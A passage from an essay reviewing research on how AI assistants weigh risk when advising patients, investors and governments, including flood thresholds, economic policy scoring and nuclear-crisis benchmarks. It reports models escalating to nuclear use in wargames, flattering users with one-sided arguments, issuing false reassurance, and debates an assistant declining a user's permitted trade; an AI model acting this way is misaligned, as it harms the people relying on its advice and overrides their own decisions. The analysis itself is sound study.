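*Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (Avnat, Yanko and colleagues, 2026) found a similar loss of variety. It compared seven models with 137 physicians from a 2017 survey. Both groups rated how likely they would be to raise each of 12 or 13 preventive services with two patients who smoked and had obesity and high blood pressure. The visit either lasted 40 minutes or left only five minutes for prevention.

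The models ranked the services much as the physicians did, with an average correlation of 0.83. They agreed with the physicians 94% of the time on services that at least three-quarters of physicians would probably raise, or that at most a quarter would. When physicians were more divided about services, the models gave them high priority only 21% of the time. These services included advice on diet, exercise and weight in short visits, which 38% of physicians rated highly, compared with 8.8% of the models' simulated physicians.

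Physicians already give lifestyle advice less attention than its expected benefit warrants, and the models gave it even less. Patients who would rather change their habits than take more medicine may therefore not hear about that option from an assistant unless they ask. The study included no patient preferences, so it shows only the models' defaults. It told the models to follow the May 2017 guidelines and used smaller models from 2025, so newer models may do better.

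Some models chose services that would add more years of life per service than those physicians chose. That is an improvement for patients who want to live as long as possible, but the measure counts a year the same for everyone, whatever they have to give up for it.

### Labelling a model's values

A group of clinicians, ethicists and AI researchers has proposed that medical AI products carry a "Values In the Model" label, like the nutrition label on food, to tell doctors and patients about a model's defaults. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels*, a summary of the proposal, gives the example of a 60-year-old man with back pain. A system set up by a hospital that earns money from each scan recommends an MRI, while one set up by an insurer recommends waiting and physical therapy. Doctors could defend either recommendation, but the patient can't see the financial interest behind it.

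The label would show whether a system leans towards aggressive or conservative treatment, and whether it prioritises autonomy or preventing harm. Developers would also disclose any deliberate tuning, for example to recommend more procedures. To measure a system's leanings, testers would give it a library of difficult cases that patients, clinicians, insurers and others had already answered. The label could show, for instance, that a system's answers usually match those of insurers and seldom those of patients.

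The studies above suggest that such labels would be useful but hard to get right. GPT-5.2's default score was 4.0 in Basu's chest discomfort case and 3.0 in the cancer case, so one figure for the whole model would mislead doctors in both specialties. A comparison with a panel of patients or physicians would probably be more reliable than a ranking of values, because the rankings changed easily in Chandak and colleagues' study. Testers would also have to replace the cases regularly, because developers' training data may eventually include them.

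A useful label would report both a model's default advice and whether that advice changes when a patient states a preference. DeepSeek-R1 had a fairly aggressive default but responded to all eight statements in the expected direction, so it might serve a cautious patient who speaks up better than its default suggests. Such a label would mainly help hospitals choose a product, and the doctor would still have to find out what each patient wants.

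### When the patient can't answer

Some patients can no longer say what they want. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) opens with the case of S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want artificial feeding to continue. Under the standard of substituted judgment, they should try to choose as she would have chosen.

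The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed predicting a patient's wishes from surveys of people of similar age, sex and background. Critics objected that this ignores the patient's own values and reasons. Earp and colleagues propose instead to fine-tune a language model on material from the patient's own life. This could include medical records, emails, recorded conversations with doctors, and answers the patient gave, while well, to questions about treatment. The family and doctors could then ask the model what the patient would probably want.

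The best argument for the predictor is that the alternatives work badly, so even a moderately accurate one could help. Most people never write an advance directive (instructions for their care in case they can't decide), and the directives that exist often don't cover the situation. Earp and colleagues cite evidence that when the best treatment is unclear, relatives guess the patient's wishes only slightly better than chance. Many relatives also find the responsibility distressing, and some patients have nobody to speak for them.

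Early tests of related methods are encouraging. TUM's *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes a predictor built with simpler machine learning than a language model, using data from 1,811 Swiss participants. It predicted whether people would want resuscitation with up to 70.6% accuracy, better than their partners' predictions. How good that accuracy is depends on how evenly people were divided. If two-thirds wanted resuscitation, always predicting yes would be right 67% of the time.

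Adding a few facts about the patient to an ordinary chatbot's prompt may not be enough to make its recommendations follow the patient's values. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested whether language models could predict how individuals would allocate donor kidneys. Showing the models 20 of a person's earlier choices improved their predictions little or not at all, but a small neural network trained on the same 20 choices correctly predicted about 82% of that person's other choices. The 20 choices therefore contained enough information about the person's values, but the language models did not use it well.

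Some critics say a model can't respect a patient's autonomy because it doesn't understand the reasons for their wishes. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) reply that families can respect a grandfather's wish to refuse treatment without knowing his reasons. Others object to using private messages, or social media posts that show only how a person wanted to appear. Earp and colleagues would ask people in advance which sources to use, and point out that a model can run on a local computer without sending data elsewhere.

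Critics have also asked why the money shouldn't go towards advance directives instead. Earp and colleagues reply that decades of promoting directives have had limited success, and cite a review that found no evidence that advance care planning makes treatment more likely to match patients' goals. This is a good reason to try something else, but it doesn't show that a predictor would do better.

The risk that families will trust the predictor too much is harder to dismiss. A daughter who disagrees with a confident prediction may feel she has to prove it wrong. Earp and colleagues would keep the tool optional, leave the decision to people and show how certain each prediction is. But participants in Takayanagi and colleagues' investment experiment did not notice when an assistant had misread the investor they were playing, and an unconscious patient can't correct the model at all.

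*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* raises the more basic objection that a predictor is unnecessary when there is good evidence of what the patient wanted and can't help when there is none. This overlooks patients who left evidence of their wishes scattered through years of messages and records. Earp and colleagues imagine a model that finds an old email in which a man wrote, after a friend's father had a stroke, that he would never want to live like that. The family could read the email and judge for themselves how much weight to give it, which is safer than relying on a prediction alone.

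It is also unclear what the model should predict. Earp and colleagues say it should identify the treatment that best fits the patient's deeper values, even if fear or weakness of will would have led the patient to choose another. For example, a patient terrified of needles might refuse a drip they would otherwise want. This standard is close to what Mulley and colleagues ask of doctors, but it makes the predictor harder to test. Researchers can compare its answers with what healthy people say they would choose, but those choices may reflect the same fears. Preferences can also change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences in unpredictable ways, which limits both human and AI predictions.

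Some of these problems would be smaller if people used the predictor before they became ill. Two commentators on the original proposal, Ballantyne and Style, suggest that the predictor could draft an advance directive for the person to check and correct. The family would then have instructions the patient had approved, and researchers could use the corrections to see where the predictions of the person's wishes were wrong.

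## What changes when the choice affects a whole population?

An assistant advising a mayor on whether to evacuate a town has no single attitude to risk to match. An investor or a patient can tell the assistant how they feel about risk, but the mayor is choosing for thousands of people who would give different answers. Some would leave at the first warning, and others can't afford to lose a day's pay. The mayor may also fear blame for a needless evacuation, and the emergency service may have its own rule about when to act.

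### A flood warning

Suppose evacuating the town costs $2 million and would prevent a $40 million loss if a flood came. Evacuation saves money on average when the chance of a flood, multiplied by $40 million, exceeds $2 million, so the threshold is 5%. The hospital formula gives the same threshold, with a cost of $2 million for a needless evacuation and a net cost of $38 million for a missed flood.

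The forecast now puts the chance of a flood at 10%. Waiting has an expected loss of $4 million, twice the cost of leaving. An assistant that applies a 20% threshold without saying so advises the mayor to wait, which costs the town $2 million more on average than leaving. Its forecast is right, but its threshold would be right only if a flood did $10 million of preventable damage. If it answers that the risk is low and the town should keep monitoring the river, the mayor can't see where the mistake is.

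The town's threshold also hides disagreement among its residents. Suppose it has 1,000 households, and leaving costs each of them $2,000:

| | Households | Preventable loss per household | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the river | 250 | $130,000 | 1.5% |
| Uphill | 750 | $10,000 | 20% |
| Whole town | 1,000 | $40,000 on average | 5% |

At a forecast of 10%, three-quarters of households would do better to stay. The assistant's 20% threshold suits most residents but is too high for the town as a whole. The mayor might do best to evacuate only the riverside, which leaves the town $2.75 million better off on average than waiting, compared with $2 million for evacuating everyone. An assistant that gives only a yes or no for the whole town would miss that option. These figures leave out deaths and the dread of losing a home, both of which would lower the thresholds.

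A developer can easily change how readily an assistant raises the alarm, as a test of weather advice shows. Fadurudeen (2026), in *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, replayed 117 cases built from real US weather data. When the model couldn't see official alerts, 38% of its answers implied that conditions were calm while a warning was in force. Telling the model to admit that it couldn't see alerts did not help. Giving it the alerts eliminated the false reassurance, but with a neutral prompt it then raised some alarm in 87.5% of the cases that had no alert. The product's full instructions reduced that to zero, and a single sentence in them explained part of the difference.

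The alerts supplied missing facts, while the instructions affected how the model responded to them. The exact rates are uncertain because one person labelled all the answers. But an instruction of this kind applies to everyone who uses the product, including people who would prefer the extra warnings.

### What governments use models for

Governments mostly report using language models to draft and summarise. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) covers 36 member countries, excluding the United States and Germany, and mainly describes 2023 and 2024. Governments in 15 of these countries used generative AI to write reports or summaries that inform decisions, and 13 used it to help draft policy documents. Only 14 required a risk assessment before deploying an AI system, and 11 audited systems afterwards. In the United States, the GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management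 at Federal Agencies* (2025) counted 282 uses of generative AI at 11 agencies in 2024, up from 32 a year earlier.

Britain built its own tools, including Redbox, which gave civil servants access to several language models for work up to the "official sensitive" level (DSIT, *Redbox*). The central team retired its version in December 2025, but the Department for Business and Trade had already developed its own version, now called DBT Assist (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026, *From Redbox to DBT Assist*). Another tool, Parlex, searches what members of parliament have said on a subject and helps prepare ministers.

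A summary can contain a judgement about risk, just as advice can. If a briefing describes a 10% chance of flooding as "unlikely", a minister who never asked for a recommendation may decide to wait. The official counts do not measure how often this happens or how often officials follow a model's advice.

### Hidden weights in economic advice

A finance minister deciding whether to adopt a spending package needs advice that weighs several risks. *Left Leaning Models* (Chupilkin, 2025) measured how much weight language models give each one. Each prompt described a policy and forecast a better or worse result for each of seven outcomes, including growth, unemployment and the risk of bank stress. The model scored the policy from 0 (reject) to 100 (adopt). Chupilkin ran every combination of results 100 times and calculated how far each outcome moved the score.

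The table shows two of the results for a spending package. The last column divides the first effect by the second.

| Model | Effect of higher unemployment | Effect of higher risk of bank stress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −17.5 points | −12.9 points | 1.4 |
| Claude Haiku | −12.1 | −8.5 | 1.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −22.6 | −13.2 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | −36.1 | −15.0 | 2.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −41.7 | −6.7 | 6.2 |

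Chupilkin stresses the models' consistency, and all five did react most to unemployment. But to save jobs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's choices allowed a much greater risk to the banks than GPT-4o mini's did. A minister who had just lived through a banking crisis might reasonably want to protect the banks even if more jobs were lost, and a recommendation alone would not reveal the trade-off.

Chupilkin also concludes that the models lean left, because growth and inflation moved the scores less than jobs, inequality and the environment did. This result depends partly on how much each factor changed in the prompts. Growth differed by only 1.5 percentage points between the good and bad forecasts, and a larger gap might have moved the scores more. The models are also old, and they had to answer with a number and no reasoning.

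### Models in a crisis

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI have tested what models recommend to governments in international disputes. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) gave seven models 400 scenarios written by experts and varied which countries were involved. Qwen2 72B and the small Llama 3.1 8B recommended force most often, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the most restrained. When the only options were to use force or not, three models recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time, but no model recommended it that often to China, India or Russia.

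One of those three, Gemini 1.5 Pro, mostly chose to threaten force once that option was available. A model can therefore look aggressive or moderate depending on which options it is given.

In a newer test of nuclear policy, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models what a state should do in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. They repeated every prompt five times. In the crisis scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM-4.7. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats, and every model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers.

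The same prompt often produced different advice. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis prompts, and for 24% the model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. An official who asks once may get advice that a second run would contradict. Even a model that answers consistently can be hard to classify as cautious or bold. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers, yet it was the most likely both to recommend no escalation (58%) and to recommend nuclear use (1.9%).

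Models behaved far more aggressively when they played the leaders themselves. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models lead rival nuclear powers through 21 games. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. GPT-5.2 used them in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, which may explain part of the change. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent.

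*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of American MBA students in four simulations, three about international tensions and one about a wildfire. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. Both the models and the students chose more severe actions as the crises went on. Agreement was highest for the wildfire, though this may be partly because that simulation had only one round. The students were not experienced officials, so a model that disagreed with them was not necessarily wrong.

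### Does role-play predict real advice?

GPT-5.2 was tested in both nuclear studies, which gives a rough idea of how much the set-up matters. At a rate of 2% per turn, the upper limit from the advice test, it would have used nuclear weapons in about 28% of games lasting 16 turns, roughly the average length. It used them in 64% of Payne's games. The leader's role, the deadlines, the different options or the random accidents that Payne built into the game could explain the rest of the gap.

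Other researchers give reasons to expect such a gap. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) cites the hypothesis that abstract, computer-assisted wargames lead to more escalation because they hide the human consequences. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) argues that simulations with language models suit training and games better than prediction. A real adviser can also ask for more information or propose a compromise. When Jensen and colleagues added a "none of the above" option to a sample of their nuclear crisis scenarios, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers, mostly to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them.

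The percentages therefore poorly predict what a model would tell a foreign ministry. Differences between models that answered the same questions are better evidence, and the disagreement between repeated answers is a reason for caution in any use. Neither shows which model gives the best advice, because the two benchmarks have no correct answers and no human results to compare against. A government would learn more by testing the system its staff use, with its own instructions and documents, against thresholds it has already chosen.

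### When millions share one default

A popular assistant can affect a whole population even if every user asks only about their own life. Human advisers make mistakes too, but some are too cautious and others too bold, so their errors partly cancel in the total. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, set out the arithmetic. If N advisers make errors with variance σ², and the correlation between any two advisers' errors is ρ, the variance of the average error is:

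ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/N

The second term shrinks towards zero as the number of advisers grows. The first does not, however many there are.

Suppose a million people have $100,000 each, and the percentage each person holds in stocks is typically 10 points too high or too low. If the errors are independent, the total amount in stocks will be off by only about $10 million. If one assistant pushes everyone 10 points too high, an extra $10 billion goes into stocks.

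An investor loses the same amount from a poor fit whether or not others share the error. By the earlier formula, that is about $65 a year for someone with γ = 4. Whether errors cancel out matters for things that depend on the total, such as share prices or hospital queues. If some triage nurses send too many people to hospital and others too few, the number of arrivals may still be about right. But an update that made a widely used assistant slightly more cautious could send extra patients to every emergency department in the same week.

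Using models from several companies may do little to diversify decisions. Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each decision that responded to the gap between the price and the true value. The rest was correlated across models, so averaging would remove only about half of its variance, however many models were averaged. More capable models were more alike, but whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference to how similar they were. Seven models provide limited evidence, but the result casts doubt on one of the remedies in *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026), which is to mix models from different developers so that 21 ways of building a portfolio don't become "a single hidden bet".

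Similar behaviour can also be useful. In a simulated market, prices followed the true value more closely as models with accurate information replaced random traders. Ross and colleagues then gave every model the same false commentary, claiming that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high. When models did all the trading, pricing errors reached five to seven times the baseline. The experiment shows how shared errors could do damage but not how likely that is, because real news is rarely so unanimous and the market had only one asset.

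### Warnings about herding

Financial authorities are concerned that too many institutions may use the same AI models, which "could lead to herd-like behaviour", Reuters reports. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors financial risks for the G20 countries, wants supervisors to watch for firms that rely on common data or models, according to A-Team Insight. The FSB (2026) also consulted on sound practices for financial firms that adopt AI. These are warnings about what could happen, mostly at banks and other firms, not reports of a crash caused by shared AI advice.

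*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026), a simulation by an independent researcher, estimates what might happen if AI agents managed household investments and traded automatically. With one chatbot holding about 80% of worldwide use, the views of millions of clients would affect the market like those of about two independent investors. Perfect competition between providers would raise the equivalent number of investors only to 3.5.

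In Kohli's simulation, however, the market-wide selling came from automatic rules that cut clients' holdings when prices became volatile or losses passed a limit, not from shared views, which mostly moved money from one share to another. The worst falls this trading caused were 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as with a robo-adviser that held the same views but reviewed each client about once a month. Varying the rules between clients, spreading trades over several days and limiting how much the agents could trade at once reduced these falls by 63%, at no measurable cost to clients. Adding more AI providers made almost no difference.

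In a replay of the 2020 crash, agents that managed 10% of the market would have deepened the fall by about 8.6 percentage points. This projection depends on assumptions about how many clients would use such rules and how strongly their trades would move prices.

It applies even less to people who ask a chatbot for advice and then place their own trades. In the lifetime simulation by Choukhmane and colleagues, GPT-5.2 tended to leave existing investments alone when the market moved. If millions of people followed that advice, they would not all sell in a crash. But unlike investors who rebalance, they would not buy more shares after a fall either, so the market would have fewer buyers when buyers were most needed.

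## Whose attitude to risk should an assistant follow?

A default attitude to risk shared by millions of people will be too cautious for some and too bold for others. An assistant that learned each user's attitude could avoid that problem, but it isn't obvious that it should always act on what it learned. Doctors, for example, don't order every scan an anxious patient asks for. But a lawyer who settles a case because she dislikes trials, when her client would rather fight, serves the client badly.

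*Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) compares three rules for people who choose on someone else's behalf. The first allows them to use any reasonable attitude to risk, including their own. The second requires them to use one particular attitude, whoever the other person is. The third requires them to defer to the attitude of the person affected.

### Representatives and tools

Clatterbuck and colleagues apply these rules to AI agents, of which they describe two kinds. A proxy represents its user and copies the user's attitude to risk as closely as it can. A tool exists to get good results, and its developer fixes its attitude to risk or limits the range that users can choose from.

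The proxy model suits assistants that act in someone's name. Lawyers and personal assistants represent their clients to other people, so they have a special duty to act as the client would. If an assistant negotiates a contract far more aggressively than its user would, it misrepresents the user even if the contract turns out well. The user may also have some grounds to deny responsibility for what the assistant did.

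Doctors and travel agents don't represent people in this way. Patients go to a doctor to get well, and a doctor need not perform a risky operation because the patient is bold. Fund managers also fit the tool model. In many American retirement plans, experts design a few portfolios and workers choose among them. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce a menu of this kind from Charles Schwab, with hypothetical results for $10,000 invested from 1970 to 2014:

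| Portfolio | Shares | Final value | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 30% | $389,519 | 14.0% |
| Moderate | 60% | $676,126 | 32.3% |
| Aggressive | 80% | $892,028 | 44.4% |

Customers decide how much risk to take, but only within limits, since no portfolio is all shares or all bonds. They can also see what each choice would have meant in dollars, which is more informative than a question about whether they are "moderate" investors.

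Clatterbuck and colleagues lean towards the tool model. They doubt that developers can measure anyone's attitude to risk well enough to copy it, and they worry that assistants that faithfully copy reckless people's attitudes would do harm. Better measurement methods could ease the first concern but would not ease the second.

Developers can also combine the two models. An assistant might copy the user's attitude within set limits, or start from a default that each user can partly adjust. How closely it should copy the user may depend on whether it only gives advice or also acts for the user. A user can ignore advice that is too bold, but may not be able to stop a trade the assistant makes. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants were significantly more likely to decline AI help when the AI would act for them than when it would advise them on the same task.

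### A taste or a mistake?

Suppose a cautious client discovers that her adviser secretly made a huge bet with her retirement savings. The bet paid off, and she now has slightly more than safe investments would have given her. Clatterbuck and colleagues ask whether she has lost anything she values. She hasn't if her caution was only a way to end up with enough money, but if she minds the risk itself, the adviser has wronged her even though the bet paid off. Many welfare economists judge people's welfare by the risks they choose to take, largely because they are wary of paternalism, or overriding people's choices for their own good.

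Expected-utility theorists accept caution that comes from the falling value of each extra dollar, but they regard any further caution as a mistake. They argue partly from the axioms of consistent choice and partly from what happens in the long run. For example, many people would refuse a coin toss that pays $1,000 on heads and costs $750 on tails, but would accept 100 such tosses. A single toss loses money half the time, while 100 tosses gain $12,500 on average and lose money overall only about 7% of the time. Someone who is offered the tosses one at a time and refuses each one gives up that average gain, perhaps without noticing.

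Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, defends a theory in which such caution can be rational. She argues that probabilities and utilities leave open how to combine possible outcomes into a single value, and that taking the average is only one reasonable way. In her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, each person also has a risk function r, which determines how much weight an uncertain benefit gets. For a gamble with two outcomes, where p is the probability of the better one:

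value = u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)]

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might have r(p) = p², which gives a 50% chance of a benefit a weight of only 25%. A coin flip that gains 10 units of utility on heads and loses 1 on tails has an expected utility of 4.5. Because the outcomes are measured in utility, they already account for extra money being worth less to people who have more. The cautious person is certain of at least −1 and has a 50% chance of 11 more, so they value the flip at −1 + 0.25 × 11 = 1.75. They would choose a sure 3 over the flip, while an expected-utility maximiser would choose the flip.

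The economist Maurice Allais devised a well-known pair of choices that favours Buchak's side. Most people prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If the utility of money is all that matters, nobody should hold both preferences, because the first choice is the same as the second with an 89% chance of $1 million added to each option. With r(p) = p², both preferences make sense for someone who values $5 million about twice as much as $1 million.

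In *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, Pettigrew (2020) replies that the orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's can. One way is to describe the outcomes more fully. Ending up with nothing may feel worse after turning down a sure million than after losing a long shot, and that regret can count as part of the outcome.

If Pettigrew is right, an assistant can't work out when to correct a cautious user by choosing between the theories. A more practical test is whether the user keeps the preference after seeing what it leads to. If an investor has been refusing the coin tosses one at a time and changes her mind when she learns about the 7%, she had been making a mistake. If she still refuses all 100, an assistant has little reason to think it knows better.

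Respecting people's attitudes to risk does not require thinking them all sensible. Buchak distinguishes coherent attitudes from reasonable ones. Someone who never leaves home for fear of a car accident may be consistent, but gives too much weight to the worst case. Buchak admits that nobody can draw a precise line between reasonable and unreasonable attitudes, though some cases are clear.

### The case for a cautious default

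An assistant often has to answer before it knows the user's attitude to risk. Buchak gives the example of an acquaintance whose shoulder pain is equally likely to come from a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would greatly relieve a spasm but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and mildly soothe a pulled muscle. People could reasonably choose either treatment for themselves. But Buchak thinks you should choose ice for the acquaintance, because you shouldn't expose him to a risk he might not have taken.

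Her general rule is to assume the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk until you know the person's own, and then to "choose for him as he would choose for himself". The rule treats risk differently from other tastes. If you are buying ice cream for someone and most people like chocolate, chocolate is a sensible guess. But if a sizeable minority would refuse heat, the fact that most people would choose it does not justify using it on a stranger.

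Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss another of Buchak's examples, in which a driver finds that the back seat belts are broken. She needs all her passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but she doesn't need their permission to fix the belts and arrive late. This fits the idea of a duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable precautions against harming others. A developer that has never met its users seems to have the same duty, and even more reason to be unsure what risks they would accept.

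Buchak (2026) has since closely linked risky choices for others to the problem of sharing benefits and burdens among people. In her earlier work, she gives extra weight to the interests of the worse off. For a single person, this would mean that the version of you who ends up in intense pain has a stronger claim than the version who gets a little extra relief.

### What caution costs

Mogensen (2024) reports in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* that Buchak suggests a person can reasonably care about five times as much about the worse half of the outcomes as about the better half, but not much more. At that limit, r(0.5) is 1/6. An assistant that used this limit as its default would value the coin flip with an average of 4.5 at only −1 + 11/6 = 0.83, so it would give up more than 80% of the average to avoid the risk.

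The effect on savings could be large. In a simplified version of the earlier market, shares beat the safe account by 23 percentage points in a good year and fall short by 13 in a bad one, with equal odds, so they gain 5 points on average. With a weight of 1/6 on the good year, they are worth −13 + 36/6 = −7 points, and the assistant would recommend no shares to anyone whose attitude to risk it didn't know. By the earlier formula, that costs a bold investor (γ = 2) almost 2% a year. If the assistant applied the same weights to a 20-year period as a whole, it would recommend shares, because good and bad years would largely offset one another. A developer who sets a "cautious default" therefore also needs to specify the period over which it applies.

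Clatterbuck and colleagues object that the argument for caution includes the harm of a loss but leaves out the harm of missing a gain. A client whose adviser is too timid has lost a chance at something valuable and has grounds for complaint. Treating this complaint as weaker than that of a client who loses money assumes the risk aversion that the argument was supposed to justify.

This objection is strongest for ordinary savings, where missing a gain reduces someone's retirement money as much as an equal loss. It is weaker for a heart attack, because death is irreversible. Even in medicine, it can be unclear which option is cautious. Sending someone with a doubtful symptom to hospital protects their health, but may leave an uninsured person with a bill they can't pay. Hecht (2021), in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices*, argues that it can be permissible to take a riskier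 option for another person even when it doesn't have the highest expected utility, and that this is easiest to justify when every option is bad.

Developers also have their own reasons to prefer caution, since a cautious default can protect them at the user's expense. A client who loses half her savings will know whom to blame, but she may never find out if cautious advice leaves her to retire with half of what she could have had.

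On the other hand, a developer may give too little weight to risk because it sees so many users at once. In LSE's *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021), the philosopher Johanna Thoma argues that the right choice can depend on whether designers consider each person's decision separately or the combined effect. If a million users each accept one of the $1,000 coin tosses, they are almost certain to gain about $125 million in total, but about half of them lose $750 each and the winners don't compensate them. An assistant that gives personal advice should look at the toss as each user does, while a health service that pays for everyone's care has more reason to look at the total.

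For a designer, respecting each person's attitude to risk may conflict with caring only about results. Mogensen constructs a case, based on Allais's gambles, in which two people are offered two plans and both prefer their own prospects under the same plan. Yet whichever lottery ticket is drawn, the two plans pay out the same amounts and differ at most in who gets which amount. Someone who judges plans only by how much good they produce therefore has no reason to choose the plan that both people prefer.

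An assistant that can ask users about their attitude to risk has much less need for a default. Buchak's own rule requires deference to that attitude once it is known, and *Taking Risks on Behalf of Others* (Zhou, 2026), a Princeton thesis about therapeutic AI, reaches the same conclusion for patients. A cautious default makes most sense as a temporary measure, when the possible loss is grave and permanent and there is no time to ask. It is hard to defend as a long-term policy for people who have said what they want.

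### When the user's attitude is a poor guide

Deferring to the user is simple only if the user has one stable, well-informed attitude to risk and bears the consequences alone. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish what people say they prefer, what their behaviour suggests and what would best serve their deeper values. A saver may refuse all risk and also want a comfortable retirement that a savings account can't provide. If an assistant quietly acts on its own guess about her deeper values, it may overrule a refusal that she meant. The warning about noisy answers did this to people who had refused all risk, raising their average recommended shareholding from 4% to 22%.

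Showing her the likely shortfall and asking again would be better. *SIGMA* (2026), a study of how to train models on written principles, includes a similar principle that the assistant should explain risks the person may have missed and then respect their choice on matters that are theirs to decide, because needless gatekeeping also harms the people it is meant to help.

The bold investor with $100,000 in savings and an $80,000 bill is willing to take more risk than he has the capacity for. Without challenging his attitude to risk, an assistant can tell him that a 40% fall in the market would leave him unable to pay the bill. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that a human adviser can't stop a client from putting all his savings into cryptocurrency but has no obligation to help him do it. Likewise, if the investor still wants the shares, an assistant could answer his questions honestly but decline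 to place the trade. The case for declining is stronger if the $80,000 is for his children's school fees, because he would be risking their welfare as well as his own.

When the danger falls mainly on other people, an assistant has little reason to follow its user's attitude to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a passenger who hates being late and whose self-driving car calculates that it is most likely to arrive on time by driving 30 miles an hour over the limit. The passenger's attitude to lateness can't justify a risk that pedestrians never accepted, so the developer should set limits that no user can override. Less obvious harms can build up when many agents each take slightly more risk than people do. On a road where everyone speeds, a careful driver may have to speed too, and cautious people in a market full of risk-taking AI agents could face similar pressure to take more risk.

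An assistant may also have helped to create the attitude it defers to. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), a chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Someone half inclined to buy a risky fund could come away convinced, and an assistant that then deferred to this conviction would partly be following its own influence. According to the same paper, a flattering reply can still improve a decision if it raises points the user had neglected.

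An assistant can also influence its user's attitude to risk. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with assistants, describes some in which the assistant told users what to do about spending, dating or careers without asking what risks they found acceptable. Users often adopted its standards. What they later say about risk is therefore weak evidence of what they would have wanted without the advice. A preference recorded before the advice began would be a better guide, though it might be less well informed.

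Some of these users kept asking whether their choices were okay, which suggests that they had no settled view. Buchak's cautious default is meant for cases where the adviser doesn't know the person's attitude to risk, but these users may not have formed one yet. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026) describes the resulting dilemma for emotionally sensitive conversations. An assistant undermines people's autonomy and trust if it overrides their requests, but it neglects its duty of care if it simply complies. The paper adds that existing methods give little guidance on the options in between.

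One such option for an undecided investor is a small, reversible step, such as putting a tenth of her savings in shares and seeing how she feels after the first bad month. This lets her form an attitude to risk from experience, and she loses little if she hates it. Someone with chest pain at midnight has no such step to take, so the assistant has to rely on a default attitude to risk, and a cautious one is easier to justify.

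### What a developer owes its users

Recent work on AI ethics has shifted its focus from the assistant's behaviour to the company behind it. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) argues that conversational AI should meet the standard of a fiduciary, someone who, like a trustee, must put another person's interests first. It calls for loyalty to users, disclosure of conflicts of interest and less reliance on engagement metrics.

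In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) gives the fuller argument and places the duties on the developer. A developer controls how the assistant behaves, users can't check whether it serves their interests, and its design encourages them to rely on it. Lange thinks a general-purpose assistant can meet these conditions after months of ordinary use. The developer then owes its users loyalty, care, good faith and candour.

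These duties apply to advice about risk even when nobody loses money. A trustee who puts a client's funds into her own business is disloyal even if the business thrives. Likewise, a developer would be disloyal if it let an assistant encourage frequent trading because frequent traders open the app more, whatever their profits. Care requires the developer to look for harm that builds up too slowly for users to notice, such as a portfolio drifting into far more risk than its owner wanted. Candour requires it to tell users about important changes.

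Lange imagines a developer that makes its assistant challenge users more often because it believes this is good for them. The developer announces the change in advance, gives its reasons and expects to lose business. Lange considers this paternalism a breach of good faith, even if the developer is right, because people who had come to rely on the old version never authorised the developer to act on its own view of their good. Lange allows changes made to obey the law or protect other people, if that is the real reason for them.

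The same would hold for a developer that decided its users were too timid and updated the assistant to recommend more shares. Lange would want the developer to record its reasons and consider letting users keep the old setting. But he leaves developers wide freedom over the initial design, so someone who joined the day before the update would have a complaint, while someone who joined the day after would not, although both would get the same advice. Lange's account therefore protects people's expectations better than it ensures that advice suits them. It also doesn't settle whether an assistant should be a proxy or a tool, since a loyal developer could offer both.

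Lange acknowledges objections to broader proposals of this kind, including that the word "fiduciary" might discourage stronger regulation. He answers them partly by limiting his claims to assistants that people use over long periods.

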